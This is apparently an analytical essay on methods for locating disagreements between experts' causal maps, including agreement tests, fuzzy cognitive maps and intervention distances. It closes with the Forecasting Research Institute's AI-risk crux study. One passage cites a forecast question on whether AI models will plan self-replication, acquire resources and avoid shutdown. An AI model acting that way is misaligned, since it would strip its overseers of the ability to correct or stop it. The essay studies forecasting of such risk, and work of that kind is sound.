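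But path counts do not explain why new tasks → collaboration ranked above new tasks → job satisfaction. Each link is part of three paths, and ratings of new tasks → job satisfaction varied almost twice as much. Averaging probably explains much of the difference. Collaboration has only two indirect paths, so each makes up half of that goal's total effect and an eighth of the final score. Job satisfaction has three, so each makes up a twelfth of the score. For the employee in the example, a one-point change in the rating of new tasks → collaboration moves the score by 0.11, compared with 0.06 for new tasks → job satisfaction.

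The researchers' choice of links therefore influences which ones turn out to be crucial. If they had added a link from IT systems to collaboration and every employee had answered that there was no such effect, nobody's beliefs would have changed. But collaboration would have three indirect paths instead of two, and productivity and quality would have eleven instead of ten. The employee's score would move from -1.08 to -0.91, and the link new tasks → collaboration would lose a third of its weight in the collaboration goal. Adding up the path effects instead of averaging them would avoid this problem, but the scores would no longer be confined to the original scale.

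The link merger → job satisfaction ranks low because the score includes only indirect paths. It counts the merger's effect on job satisfaction only where job satisfaction goes on to affect productivity or quality, and leaves out job satisfaction as an end in itself. But job satisfaction is one of the four goals, so someone who thinks the merger made employees much happier has a good reason to approve of it.

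The reason was that the questions about the merger's effect on each goal asked for the overall effect, and Septer and colleagues used the answers to check their calculations. An overall effect already includes whatever the merger does through IT systems, new tasks and responsibility, so adding it in full to those paths would count some effects twice. But the same problem affects the remaining paths. If an employee's rating of merger → job satisfaction already includes the effect of new IT systems, the path merger → job satisfaction → productivity repeats part of merger → IT systems → job satisfaction → productivity.

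So the employees' third-largest disagreement could be important even though the formula gave it almost no weight, because it was about one of the outcomes they were supposed to be evaluating. If the direct link had counted as a fourth path to job satisfaction, each point on it would have moved the employee's score by 1/16, or about 0.06, instead of leaving it unchanged. To avoid the ambiguity, a researcher could ask separately for the overall effect and for any effect that does not work through the other concepts on the list.

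### Links that matter only together

Agreement on one link can be useless unless people also agree on another. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Nora each rate two links, and each person's conclusion is the sum of their two ratings.

| | Link A | Link B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| Tom | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| Nora | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The average rating of each link is 0. If the three agree on 0 for link A, their conclusions become -1, 0 and +1, which are as far apart as before. Agreeing on 0 for link B alone gives +1, -1 and 0, which are no closer. Agreeing on both removes the entire disagreement. Settling one link does not help because the ratings of the two links partly offset each other. Ruth's optimism about link A had been cancelling her pessimism about link B, so settling only one of them moves her conclusion away from 0.

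Where two links are never part of the same path, there is a simple formula for this:

joint reduction in variance = reduction from A + reduction from B - 2 × Cov(change from A, change from B)

Each change is the amount by which agreement on a link moves a person's score. The covariance of the changes is positive if agreement on A and agreement on B tend to move the same people's scores in the same direction, and negative if they tend to move them in opposite directions. In the example, each single reduction is 0, the covariance is -1/3, and the joint reduction is 2/3, which is all of the variance.

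Septer and colleagues believed they had found a case of this in their data. They report that agreement on both merger → job satisfaction and merger → collaboration would reduce the variance to 0.102, while agreement on only one would leave it above 0.25. This would matter because a researcher who tested links one at a time would dismiss both.

But the printed figures are inconsistent. Both links start at the merger, so no path can contain both, and the formula applies. The single reductions are 0.277 - 0.255 = 0.022 and 0.277 - 0.253 = 0.024. Together they would bring the variance down to about 0.23. To get from there to 0.102, twice the covariance would have to be about -0.13, which means a covariance of about -0.065.

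It cannot be that large. Merger → job satisfaction is part of only two paths, each with a share of 1/40 in the score. The weight of the next link is at most 3, and the division by 3 cancels that, so one point on merger → job satisfaction moves the score by at most 2/40 = 0.05. The same is true of merger → collaboration. The ratings of the two links have variances of 2.133 and 1.782, so the variances of the changes are at most

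0.05² × 2.133 = 0.0053 and 0.05² × 1.782 = 0.0045

A covariance cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two variances, which is about 0.005 here, so the variance after agreement on both links must be between 0.22 and 0.24. A variance of 0.102 would require a covariance 13 times the largest possible.

The row may be mislabeled. Agreement on the merger → responsibility link alone lowers the variance to 0.117, so a pair that includes it could easily reach 0.102.

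The list of single links seems to contain a similar mistake. New tasks → quality is fourth, with a variance of 0.221 after agreement. This link is on only one path, which has a share of 1/40, so a one-point change in its rating moves the score by at most 0.025. The same is true of new tasks → productivity, which has a slightly larger rating variance and a printed value of 0.265. The ratings for new tasks → quality have a variance of 1.132, so agreement on this link changes the scores by amounts with a standard deviation of at most 0.027. Agreement can therefore lower the standard deviation of the scores from 0.526 to no less than 0.499, which gives a variance of at least 0.499² = 0.249, above the listed 0.221.

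Neither error affects the three highest-ranked links, but they leave the study without an example of links that matter only together. In the other three pairs that Septer and colleagues report, agreement on both links reduces the variance by less than the sum of the reductions from each link alone. For example, agreement on merger → responsibility reduces it by 0.160 and agreement on new tasks → collaboration by 0.087, a total of 0.247, but agreement on both reduces it by only 0.210. The covariance is positive in all three pairs, so the beliefs tended to reinforce each other. Employees who thought the merger had done harm through changes in responsibility presumably tended to think it had also done harm through new tasks and IT systems.

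The effect could still occur among AI experts. An economist might expect AI to weaken workers a great deal but think governments depend little on them, while a political scientist thinks the reverse. Settling only one of these questions could move their conclusions further apart. Suppose Ruth gives the two links of a path weights of 3 and 1, and Tom gives them weights of 1 and 3. The path has an effect of 3 × 1 / 3 = 1 in both maps. If they now agree on 2 for the first link, the effect becomes 2 × 1 / 3 = 0.67 for Ruth and 2 × 3 / 3 = 2 for Tom.

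### What it means to agree on the average

People who investigate a disputed link may not end up at the average of their earlier opinions. If a panel is evenly split over a link's sign, the average may be 0, which none of the experts believes, and good evidence might well prove one side right.

An average of 0 also makes a link look more important than it is, because it reduces the effect of every path containing that link to 0. Suppose Ruth rates the two links of a chain +3 and +1, and Tom rates them -3 and +3. The path's effect is +1 for Ruth and -3 for Tom, a gap of 4. If they agree on 0, their average, for the first link, both effects become 0 and the gap disappears, including the part that came from their disagreement about the second link. If they agree on +3 instead, the effects are +1 and +3, and a gap of 2 remains. This may partly explain the dramatic result for merger → responsibility,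 if the average rating of that link was close to 0.

Septer and colleagues call the mean a natural reference point but mention several others, such as the most common rating or the rating of a group of experts. They also suggest that a politician could use the method to work out which links to persuade voters of. For a panel of experts, it would make sense to run the test several times, assuming agreement at +2, 0 and -2, for example. Links that bring the conclusions closer together whichever value the experts agree on would be better candidates for further research than links that do so only at 0.

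The test also leaves out disagreements about what matters. Septer and colleagues had no data on how important each goal was to each employee, so they gave all four goals the same weight. The employee in the example would score -0.56 if only productivity counted and -1.67 if only collaboration did. Two employees with identical maps could therefore hold different attitudes. Similarly, Ruth and Tom might agree on everything that AI will do to jobs, elections and culture, but disagree about whether the outcome counts as "disempowerment". Asking each expert to weight the goals before rating any links would show how much of the disagreement is about what matters.

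The test also cannot find a crucial link that is not on the list. The researchers selected links that some interviewees considered strong and that all or most of the others believed to exist. They dropped links that only one interviewee had mentioned and that this person had described as weak. This was a sensible way to keep the questionnaire short, but it favours links whose existence is widely accepted. In a panel on disempowerment, an unusual link that only two or three experts have thought of could explain why their estimates are so low. It would be safer to keep any link that someone considers strong, even if nobody else mentions it.

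This analysis covers only how the scores would change. Septer and colleagues propose an experiment to find out whether discussing the crucial links would also bring the people themselves closer together. Half of a group would discuss the issue freely, and the other half would discuss the links the test had identified. If the method works, the conflict should shrink more in the half that discussed the links.

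### One expert can change the ranking

A slightly different group of experts might have ranked the links differently, which matters most for small panels. Suppose five experts rate links A and B, and each expert's conclusion is again the sum of the two ratings.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link A | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Link B | 0 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |

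The experts' conclusions have a variance of 2.24. Agreement on link A would reduce it to 0.80 and agreement on link B only to 1.44, so A is the crucial link. But this result depends on including expert 1, because the other four agree on link A and disagree only about link B.

Resampling can detect this without recruiting more experts. A computer draws five experts at random from the panel, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It repeats the agreement test on this new panel and records which link comes first. After several thousand repetitions, the researcher can report how often each link came first. Expert 1 is missing from about a third of these panels (0.8^5 = 0.33), and in all of those link A makes no difference. A reader who knew this would ask expert 1 for an explanation before spending a research budget on link A.

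Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, warn that this procedure, known as the bootstrap, can be misleading when two items are nearly tied. Suppose two links are equally important among all experts, but one is slightly ahead in the panel by luck. Every resample is drawn from that panel, so the same link will tend to win too often. Hall and Miller show that drawing fewer people than the panel contains can correct this, because small leads then count for less. But the researcher has to choose how many to draw, and a panel of a dozen experts leaves little room to draw fewer.

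A related check is to leave people out and see whether the results change. *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy* (2016) recommends it for measures of how central each symptom is in a network estimated statistically from patients' answers. The researcher removes a growing share of the patients and compares each new set of centralities with the original. The stability coefficient is the largest share that can be removed while the correlation between the two sets stays at 0.7 or higher with 95% probability. It should be at least 0.25 and preferably above 0.5, although the paper calls these limits somewhat arbitrary. In a simulated example where all the symptoms were equally central, the coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.08, a sign that the apparent ranking was noise.

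The same check would work for crucial links, using the reduction in variance instead of centrality. A coefficient of 0.25 would mean that the ranking holds when about 23 of the 94 employees are dropped from the data. In a panel of 12 experts, it would have to hold when three are dropped.

Septer and colleagues report no such check, but a rough calculation suggests how much it might matter. If scores follow a normal distribution, the standard error of their variance is about √(2/(n - 1)) times the variance, which is 15% for 94 employees and 47% for ten experts. Merger → responsibility probably ranks first, since its 0.117 is far from the next link's 0.190. The order of the next two links, at 0.190 and 0.205, could easily change in another sample of employees. Only resampling the original answers could settle this, because both figures come from the same people and their errors are related.

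### Maps with feedback loops

The agreement test works only for maps without feedback loops. A path that enters a loop can go round it any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths and no total to divide by. Septer and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing 22 links that form no loops. They say that people rarely mention loops, and that only one came up in their own interviews, between job satisfaction and quality of output. Asked about it, the interviewee said the effect ran mainly from job satisfaction to quality. They also cite researchers who believe that loops are common in real life and that a map without any should raise questions.

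Leaving out loops may be acceptable for a merger that has already happened, but arguments about AI-driven disempowerment often depend on loops, as Ruth's and Tom's do.

To apply the agreement test to their maps, a researcher would have to break the loops, most naturally by removing the link from the rules back to AI's share of work. The strictness of the rules would then no longer affect anything. If the goal is to preserve workers' bargaining power, Tom's extra link, from AI's share of work to stricter rules, would not affect the score. Both experts would get the same score, and the test would find no crucial link, although their estimates are far apart. A simulation that follows the effects around the loops step by step could keep the link from the rules to AI's share of work.

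## Comparing maps by what they predict

Simulation lets a researcher compare Ruth's and Tom's maps without cutting their loops. The researcher makes the same change in both maps, such as a fall in the price of AI, follows the effects around the loops, and compares the final results. Lavin, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2018) raised this approach in a simulation conference paper, *Should we simulate mental models to assess whether they agree?* The question is worth asking because the measures of structure covered so far reveal little about what the maps predict.

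### How a fuzzy cognitive map runs

A fuzzy cognitive map is a causal map with weights between -1 and 1 that a computer can run step by step. Every concept has a value, and at each step the computer works out all the new values from the old ones. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, give the usual rule:

new value of concept j = f(Σ value of i × w_ij + I_j)

The sum runs over all concepts i, w_ij is the weight of the link from i to j, and I_j is any input to j from outside the map. The squashing function f keeps values within a fixed range so that they can't grow without limit in a reinforcing loop. The simplest f is a threshold, which sets a concept to 1 ("on") if its total input is above 0 and to 0 ("off") otherwise.

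Osoba and Kosko illustrate the rule with a map of a group of dolphins that may meet a shark. Every link in the map has a weight of +1 or -1.

| Cause (row), effect (column) | Clustering | Fatigue | Rest | Threat | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | – | +1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Fatigue | 0 | – | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| Rest | 0 | -1 | – | +1 | -1 |
| Threat | +1 | 0 | -1 | – | +1 |
| Flight | -1 | +1 | 0 | -1 | – |

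A shark appears, so only threat is on at the start.

1. Threat adds 1 to clustering and 1 to flight, and takes 1 from rest. Clustering and flight switch on. Threat gets no input and switches off.
2. Clustering and flight each add 1 to fatigue, which switches on with an input of 2. Flight takes 1 from clustering, and nothing supports flight, so both switch off.
3. Fatigue adds 1 to rest, and only rest is on.
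4. Rest adds 1 to threat, because resting dolphins attract sharks. Only threat is on, as at the start.

The map now repeats these four states forever. If the researcher holds threat on, to represent a shark that stays, the map settles into a different cycle of three states. The dolphins are tired, then they cluster, then they cluster and flee while tired. Rest never switches on in this cycle, because fatigue adds 1 to its input and the shark subtracts 1, which leaves 0. Osoba and Kosko nonetheless describe the dolphins as trying to rest.

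A map with on/off concepts must end in a repeating cycle or a fixed point, a state that no longer changes. Five concepts, for example, have only 2^5 = 32 possible combinations of values, so a combination must recur within 32 steps, and the map repeats from then on. Maps with continuous values have no such guarantee. *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) lists chaos as a third possible outcome, in which the values keep changing without a repeating pattern.

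### The same structural distance, different forecasts

Ruth's, Tom's and Nora's maps are small enough to run by hand. They differ only in the link from AI's share of work to the strictness of rules, which Ruth rates 0, Tom +2 and Nora -2. The distance ratio between Ruth's map and either of the others is therefore 2/36.

To run the maps, ratings of 1 and 2 become weights of 0.25 and 0.5, the values used for weak and medium links in the Yusufeli dam study. A value of 0 now means "as today", and positive and negative values mean a rise or a fall. The squashing function leaves values between -1 and 1 alone and cuts off anything beyond. A lasting fall in the price of AI adds 0.4 to AI's share of work at every step. Tom's map starts like this:

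- Step 1: AI's share rises to 0.4. Nothing else has changed yet.
- Step 2: Bargaining power falls to -0.5 × 0.4 = -0.2. The rules tighten to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- Step 3: The stricter rules reduce AI's share to 0.4 - 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The rules ease to 0.5 × 0.4 - 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.15, because workers have lost some of their influence.

After more steps, each smaller than the last, the values settle. The other two maps settle as well.

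| Value at the fixed point | Ruth | Tom | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Bargaining power | -0.21 | -0.17 | -0.29 |
| Strictness of rules | -0.05 | 0.13 | -0.36 |

A simple measure of the gap between two fixed points is the square root of the summed squared differences. The gap is 0.21 between Ruth and Tom and 0.36 between Ruth and Nora, although both pairs have the same structural distance. Tom also expects stricter rules than today, while Ruth and Nora expect laxer ones.

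The loops explain why Nora ends up further from Ruth than Tom does. Every loop in these maps passes through AI's share of work, whose final value is

AI's share = push / (1 - L)

where L is the sum of the products of the weights around each loop. The loop that all three accept contributes 0.0625. Tom's balancing loop contributes -0.25 and Nora's reinforcing loop +0.25, so L is 0.0625 for Ruth, -0.1875 for Tom and 0.3125 for Nora. The effect of a given change in L grows as L approaches 1. A disputed link therefore matters more in a map that already has strong reinforcing loops, which the distance ratio cannot show.

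### Bare signs in a map of war and peace

Experts may find it hard to state how strong a causal link is. Osoba and Kosko think experts are far more likely to agree on the signs of links than on both signs and strengths, and that the same expert may give different strengths on different days. They tested how much the strengths matter in a map of relations between the United States and China.

The map has 17 concepts and represents political scientist Graham Allison's argument about what he calls the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power challenges a dominant one. Allison looked at 16 such rivalries since the 15th century and found that 12 ended in war. Osoba and Kosko chose the weights of the map's links themselves after reading his text. Fear, a sense of entitlement and a clash of national interests each have a link of +0.3 to war, and nuclear deterrence has one of -0.2.

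Osoba and Kosko ran the map from every scenario they could form by holding input concepts on or off, and 19.3% of the scenarios ended in peace. When they replaced every positive weight with +1 and every negative weight with -1, 14.7% ended in peace. The peaceful scenarios typically had the same features in both versions, including distance between the countries, nuclear deterrence, a shared culture and open diplomatic channels. They conclude that the map is reasonably robust to errors in the size of its weights.

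Osoba and Kosko stress that these percentages are not probabilities of peace, because they count all scenarios equally and some are far more likely than others. The totals also don't show how many scenarios had a different outcome with bare signs than with the original weights. That share could be anywhere from 4.6%, if every scenario that was peaceful with bare signs was also peaceful with the original weights, to 34%, if none was. The similar features make a large overlap between the two peaceful sets likely, but a researcher comparing two experts' maps this way should count the scenarios in which their outcomes differ.

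The test varied only the strengths of the links. An analyst who read Allison differently might add a concept or reverse a sign, and Osoba and Kosko expect such disagreements. Their result supports asking experts for signs first and strengths later, at least for this map.

In one scenario, China was rising, the US had a strong defensive posture, and its public resented China. The map reached war in four steps. Osoba and Kosko found that varying diplomacy or distance didn't change this outcome, but switching on shared culture prevented the war. This is surprising because shared culture has a link of only -0.1 to war. Fear, entitlement and clashing interests together add 0.9, and nuclear deterrence and shared culture subtract 0.3, which leaves 0.6. With a threshold of 0, as in the dolphin map, war would have stayed on. The result presumably depends on a higher threshold or a different squashing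 function, a setting that isn't in Allison's text.

### Distance from the pooled map

With a panel of 20 experts there are 190 pairs to compare, so it is tempting to compare each expert with a pooled map instead. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, average the experts' link matrices and measure how far each expert's end state is from that of the group. For end states that repeat, they compare the two cycles over K steps, where K is the length of the longer cycle:

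gap = √[(1/K) Σ (distance between the two states at each step)²]

Each expert's weight in a new pooled map is then their gap divided by the sum of all the gaps. The idea comes from the law of evidence, where testimony is relevant only if it could change what the court believes. An expert who gives the same answer as the group wouldn't change that answer, so they get a weight of 0.

In the example, Tom's +0.5 and Nora's -0.5 for the disputed link cancel, so the average of the three maps is Ruth's map. Her gap is 0, Tom's is 0.21 and Nora's is 0.36. The new weights are 0 for Ruth, 0.37 for Tom and 0.63 for Nora, and the disputed link becomes 0.37 × 0.5 - 0.63 × 0.5 = -0.13. The pooled map moves towards Nora only because her forecast was the furthest from the average. If six of seven experts gave the same answer as the pooled map and the seventh made a mistake, the seventh would get all the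 weight.

(This example compares the experts' own maps. Adigun and colleagues first multiply each expert's matrix by the inverse of the pooled matrix, then compare the resulting maps with their average. These derived maps need not have the same links as the originals, so an expert might not recognise the map behind the score.)

The seven experts are synthetic. Each one's map is a randomly altered copy of a published map of 13 factors in the risk of stroke. Each link was kept with a probability of 80%, deleted with 10% and reversed in sign with 10%. The weights were also shrunk slightly, and a little noise was added. Any two experts therefore agree on whether a link exists and on its sign for about two thirds of the original links (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66). Their maps differ because of random errors, whereas real experts may disagree because they hold rival theories.

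Even so, the altered maps behaved quite differently. Apart from the state in which everything is off, one had a single fixed point, while another had two fixed points and a five-step cycle. Deleting or reversing about a fifth of the links, along with the small changes in weights, was enough to change a map's predictions.

Adigun and colleagues give one example of the effect of reweighting. When one expert had half the weight, the pooled map predicted no risk of stroke after they switched on age. The reweighted map predicted a persistent risk, which is more plausible. But they don't test whether reweighting generally makes forecasts more accurate. They could have tested this by comparing both pooled maps with the original stroke map, which they treat as the truth when generating the experts. They also suggest that separate weights for credibility could limit the influence of extreme answers.

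The gap has a flaw when end states are cycles. Adigun and colleagues start the two cycles at whichever steps make the gap largest. Two identical copies of the dolphin map would then have a gap of √2.5 ≈ 1.58 instead of 0, because one copy could be resting while the other was fleeing. Choosing the alignment that makes the gap smallest would avoid this. With that change, a researcher could use the gap to decide whom to interview next, without using it to set the weights.

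A researcher can keep opposite links such as Tom's and Nora's from cancelling out in the pooled map by giving each concept an opposite, as Osoba and Kosko mention. Tom's link would lead to "strictness of rules" and Nora's to "laxity of rules", both with positive weights, so the pooled map would keep both. This doubles the number of concepts in the map.

### Wrong conclusions about interventions

Another approach is to check whether two maps lead to the same conclusions about the effects of an intervention. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, treat one map as true and the other as an estimate. For each ordered pair of variables, they check whether someone who trusted the estimate would correctly infer, from data, how deliberately changing the first variable affects the second. The distance is the number of pairs for which this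 inference can be wrong.

The inference works by adjustment. To find the effect of X on Y, the analyst compares cases in which X's direct causes have the same values, then averages over those values:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z)

Here do(x) means that somebody sets X to x, and z stands for the values of X's direct causes. Suppose wealthier countries adopt more AI and have stricter rules. An analyst whose map has an arrow from wealth to AI adoption compares countries of equal wealth, but an analyst who reverses the arrow doesn't hold wealth fixed and wrongly attributes to AI the strict rules that are due to wealth.

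Peters and Bühlmann give an example with five variables. In the true map, X1 affects X2, and both affect Y1, Y2 and Y3. One estimate adds an arrow from Y1 to Y2, and another reverses the arrow between X1 and X2. Each estimate has one wrong link, but their structural intervention distances differ. The first has a distance of 0 because the extra adjustment for Y1 does no harm, so it leads to no wrong conclusions. The second has a distance of 8 out of 20 ordered pairs, because it can give wrong answers about the effects of X1 and X2 on each other (two pairs) and on the three other variables (six pairs). This is the largest distance that a single wrong link can cause among five variables.

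In 20,000 random pairs of maps with simulated data, the structural intervention distance always equalled the number of effects that the estimated map got wrong. Peters and Bühlmann also used the distance to compare computer methods that infer causal maps from data. With 40 variables and 100 observations, one method did best by the count of wrong links and worst by the distance. That method seems to be better at finding which variables are connected than at finding the direction of the arrows.

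The measure requires maps without loops, which rules out Ruth's, Tom's and Nora's. It also uses only the presence and direction of arrows. Dropping the link from rules to AI's share would remove the three experts' loops, but the distance between Tom's and Nora's maps would then be 0, because they draw the same arrows with opposite signs.

The distance is also 0 whenever the estimate contains every link of the true map, so an expert who draws far too many links can still get a perfect score. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the number of links between the two maps.

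The distance depends on which map the researcher treats as true, and in a panel nobody's map is known to be true. If one map has links and the other is empty, the distance is above 0 when the map with links is treated as true, but 0 when the empty one is. Peters and Bühlmann propose averaging the two directions. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that this average can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Ruth could be close to Tom, and Tom to Nora, while Ruth and Nora are further apart than those two distances combined. Sorting experts into camps by these distances would therefore be risky.

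### Settings that the experts never chose

Simulation can handle loops, signs and strengths, but it needs settings that aren't in anyone's map. *FCMpy* (2021), which describes software for running fuzzy cognitive maps, lists three update rules and four squashing functions, giving 12 combinations. The first rule is the one used above. The second adds a concept's current value to its input, so a concept doesn't switch off just because nothing supports it. The third is meant for values between 0 and 1 and treats 0.5 as neutral.

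The choice of squashing function can change which experts seem to agree. The table shows the three experts' maps under different squashing functions, with the weights, the push of 0.4 and the starting values of 0 held fixed. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-x)), is a smooth curve that keeps values between 0 and 1.

| Squashing function | AI's share: Ruth | AI's share: Tom | AI's share: Nora | Gap Ruth–Tom | Gap Ruth–Nora |
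|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at -1 and 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Logistic | 0.534 | 0.526 | 0.542 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| On/off threshold | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, repeating | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Ruth is closer to Tom with the first function, about equally close to both with the second, and identical to Nora with the third. Nora expects AI to weaken the rules, but the rules are already off in both maps and a concept cannot fall below 0, so the threshold hides this difference between her and Ruth. In Tom's map, AI spreads, the rules tighten, AI retreats, the rules lapse, and the cycle repeats. With a push of 0.6 instead of 0.4, AI's share would stay on despite the rules, and the cycle would disappear.

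*Combining Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Discrete Random Variables* (2015) says that results "strongly depend" on the squashing function and on how finely the weights are graded, and recommends interpreting the results only qualitatively, for instance by the order of the values. With the threshold function, AI's share in Tom's map averages 0.5 over its cycle, so it is the lowest of the three under every function. The forecast that Tom expects less AI at work than the others therefore holds, but whether Ruth is closer to Tom or Nora has no stable answer.

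Starting values can matter too. The dolphin map stays off if everything is off at the start, but cycles if a shark appears. Modelers usually address this by running a map from many starting points. Adigun and colleagues tried all 2^13 = 8,192 on/off combinations for their equally weighted pooled map and found that each led to one of four end states or to everything being off. An expert's forecast could then be the share of starting points that lead to each end state, although most of these combinations may never occur.

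For some maps, the starting point provably makes no difference. With the cut-off function, two runs of the same map get closer at every step if the absolute weights of the links into each concept add up to less than 1. The largest such sum in the three experts' maps is 0.75, so the largest difference between two runs shrinks by at least a quarter per step, and less than 1% of it is left after 20 steps. Maps with many strong links fail this test and need the longer check.

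Testing several functions and starting points shows which forecasts depend on the settings. When different settings give different forecasts, the researcher can take the results back to the experts. Tom could say whether he expects governments to drop their rules once AI has retreated. If he doesn't, either his map lacks a link that keeps rules in place or the on/off threshold poorly describes his beliefs.

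## Forecast questions that explain a gap in estimates of AI risk

Researchers can avoid the arbitrary settings of a simulation by asking experts how a given event would change their estimate of a risk. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate. In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI spent eight weeks looking for cruxes together in a study run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. A journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

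### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters (generalists with a talent for forecasting) and two experts in relevant fields. In a tournament the year before, all eleven had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested the first candidates. The organisers picked people for their opposing views, so the gap between the groups does not measure disagreement among experts in general.

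The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A world in which people survive in large numbers but have lost all influence to AI would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, but may have remained just as worried about disempowerment.

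The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's views. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
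|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounts for little of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to react. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

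Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the groups still disagreed. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case largely matched the other group's own. The sceptics did omit at least one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed.

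Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Two scores for a crux

To test a possible crux, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each person for the chance that the event would happen by 2030, and for their estimate of the risk if it did. They calculated the estimate for the other case themselves. If U is the catastrophe and C the event,

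P(U | not C) = [P(U) - P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 - P(C)]

The formula follows from the rule that a person's present estimate must equal the average of their two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Some answers break this rule. If someone puts the risk at 1%, the chance of an event at 20% and the risk after the event at 10%, the event alone accounts for a risk of 2%, which is more than the 1% they gave. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

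The same rule means that nobody can expect their own estimate to go up or down on average. Value of information therefore measures the expected size of the change, whatever its direction:

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U | C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(a ‖ b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 - a) × log((1 - a)/(1 - b))

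It gives the accuracy a forecaster can expect to gain by replacing the estimate b with a, if a is right. The logarithms have base 10. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. It scores 0.244 for someone who puts the risk at 25%, but 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1% and so has little uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also express each score as a share of this maximum.

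Value of discrimination applies to two people and measures how much closer together the answer should bring them. It starts from their disagreement D, the divergence between their estimates a and b added up in both directions:

D = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

value of discrimination = D now - [p × D if C happens + (1 - p) × D if it does not]

p is a compromise between the probabilities the two people give the event. The researcher converts both probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. A positive score means the two people should end up closer together, and a negative score means further apart. The maximum score is D now, because an answer can at most remove the whole disagreement.

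### Blake, Yael and an evaluation of AI models

One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, using aliases. Blake, a sceptic, gave the event a 15% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant, gave it 31.5%.

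| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

For Yael, the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032, or 1.35% of her maximum. For Blake it is less than a millionth, about 0.01% of his maximum.

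Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, so p is 0.285/1.285 = 22.2%. Blake and Yael's expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, compared with 0.493 now, so the value of discrimination is about 0.026, just over 5% of their present disagreement.

In percentage points, the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7, which is 1.0 point (4.6%) less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points. They appear to have applied the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points, which makes the narrowing look slightly larger.

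The choice of p matters more than this slip. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by her own 31.5%, so by her reckoning the gap will on average stay at 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, a negative answer is more likely than she thinks, and the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. For any two people whose estimates don't swap places,

expected change in the gap = (p - Yael's chance) × Yael's rise - (p - Blake's chance) × Blake's rise

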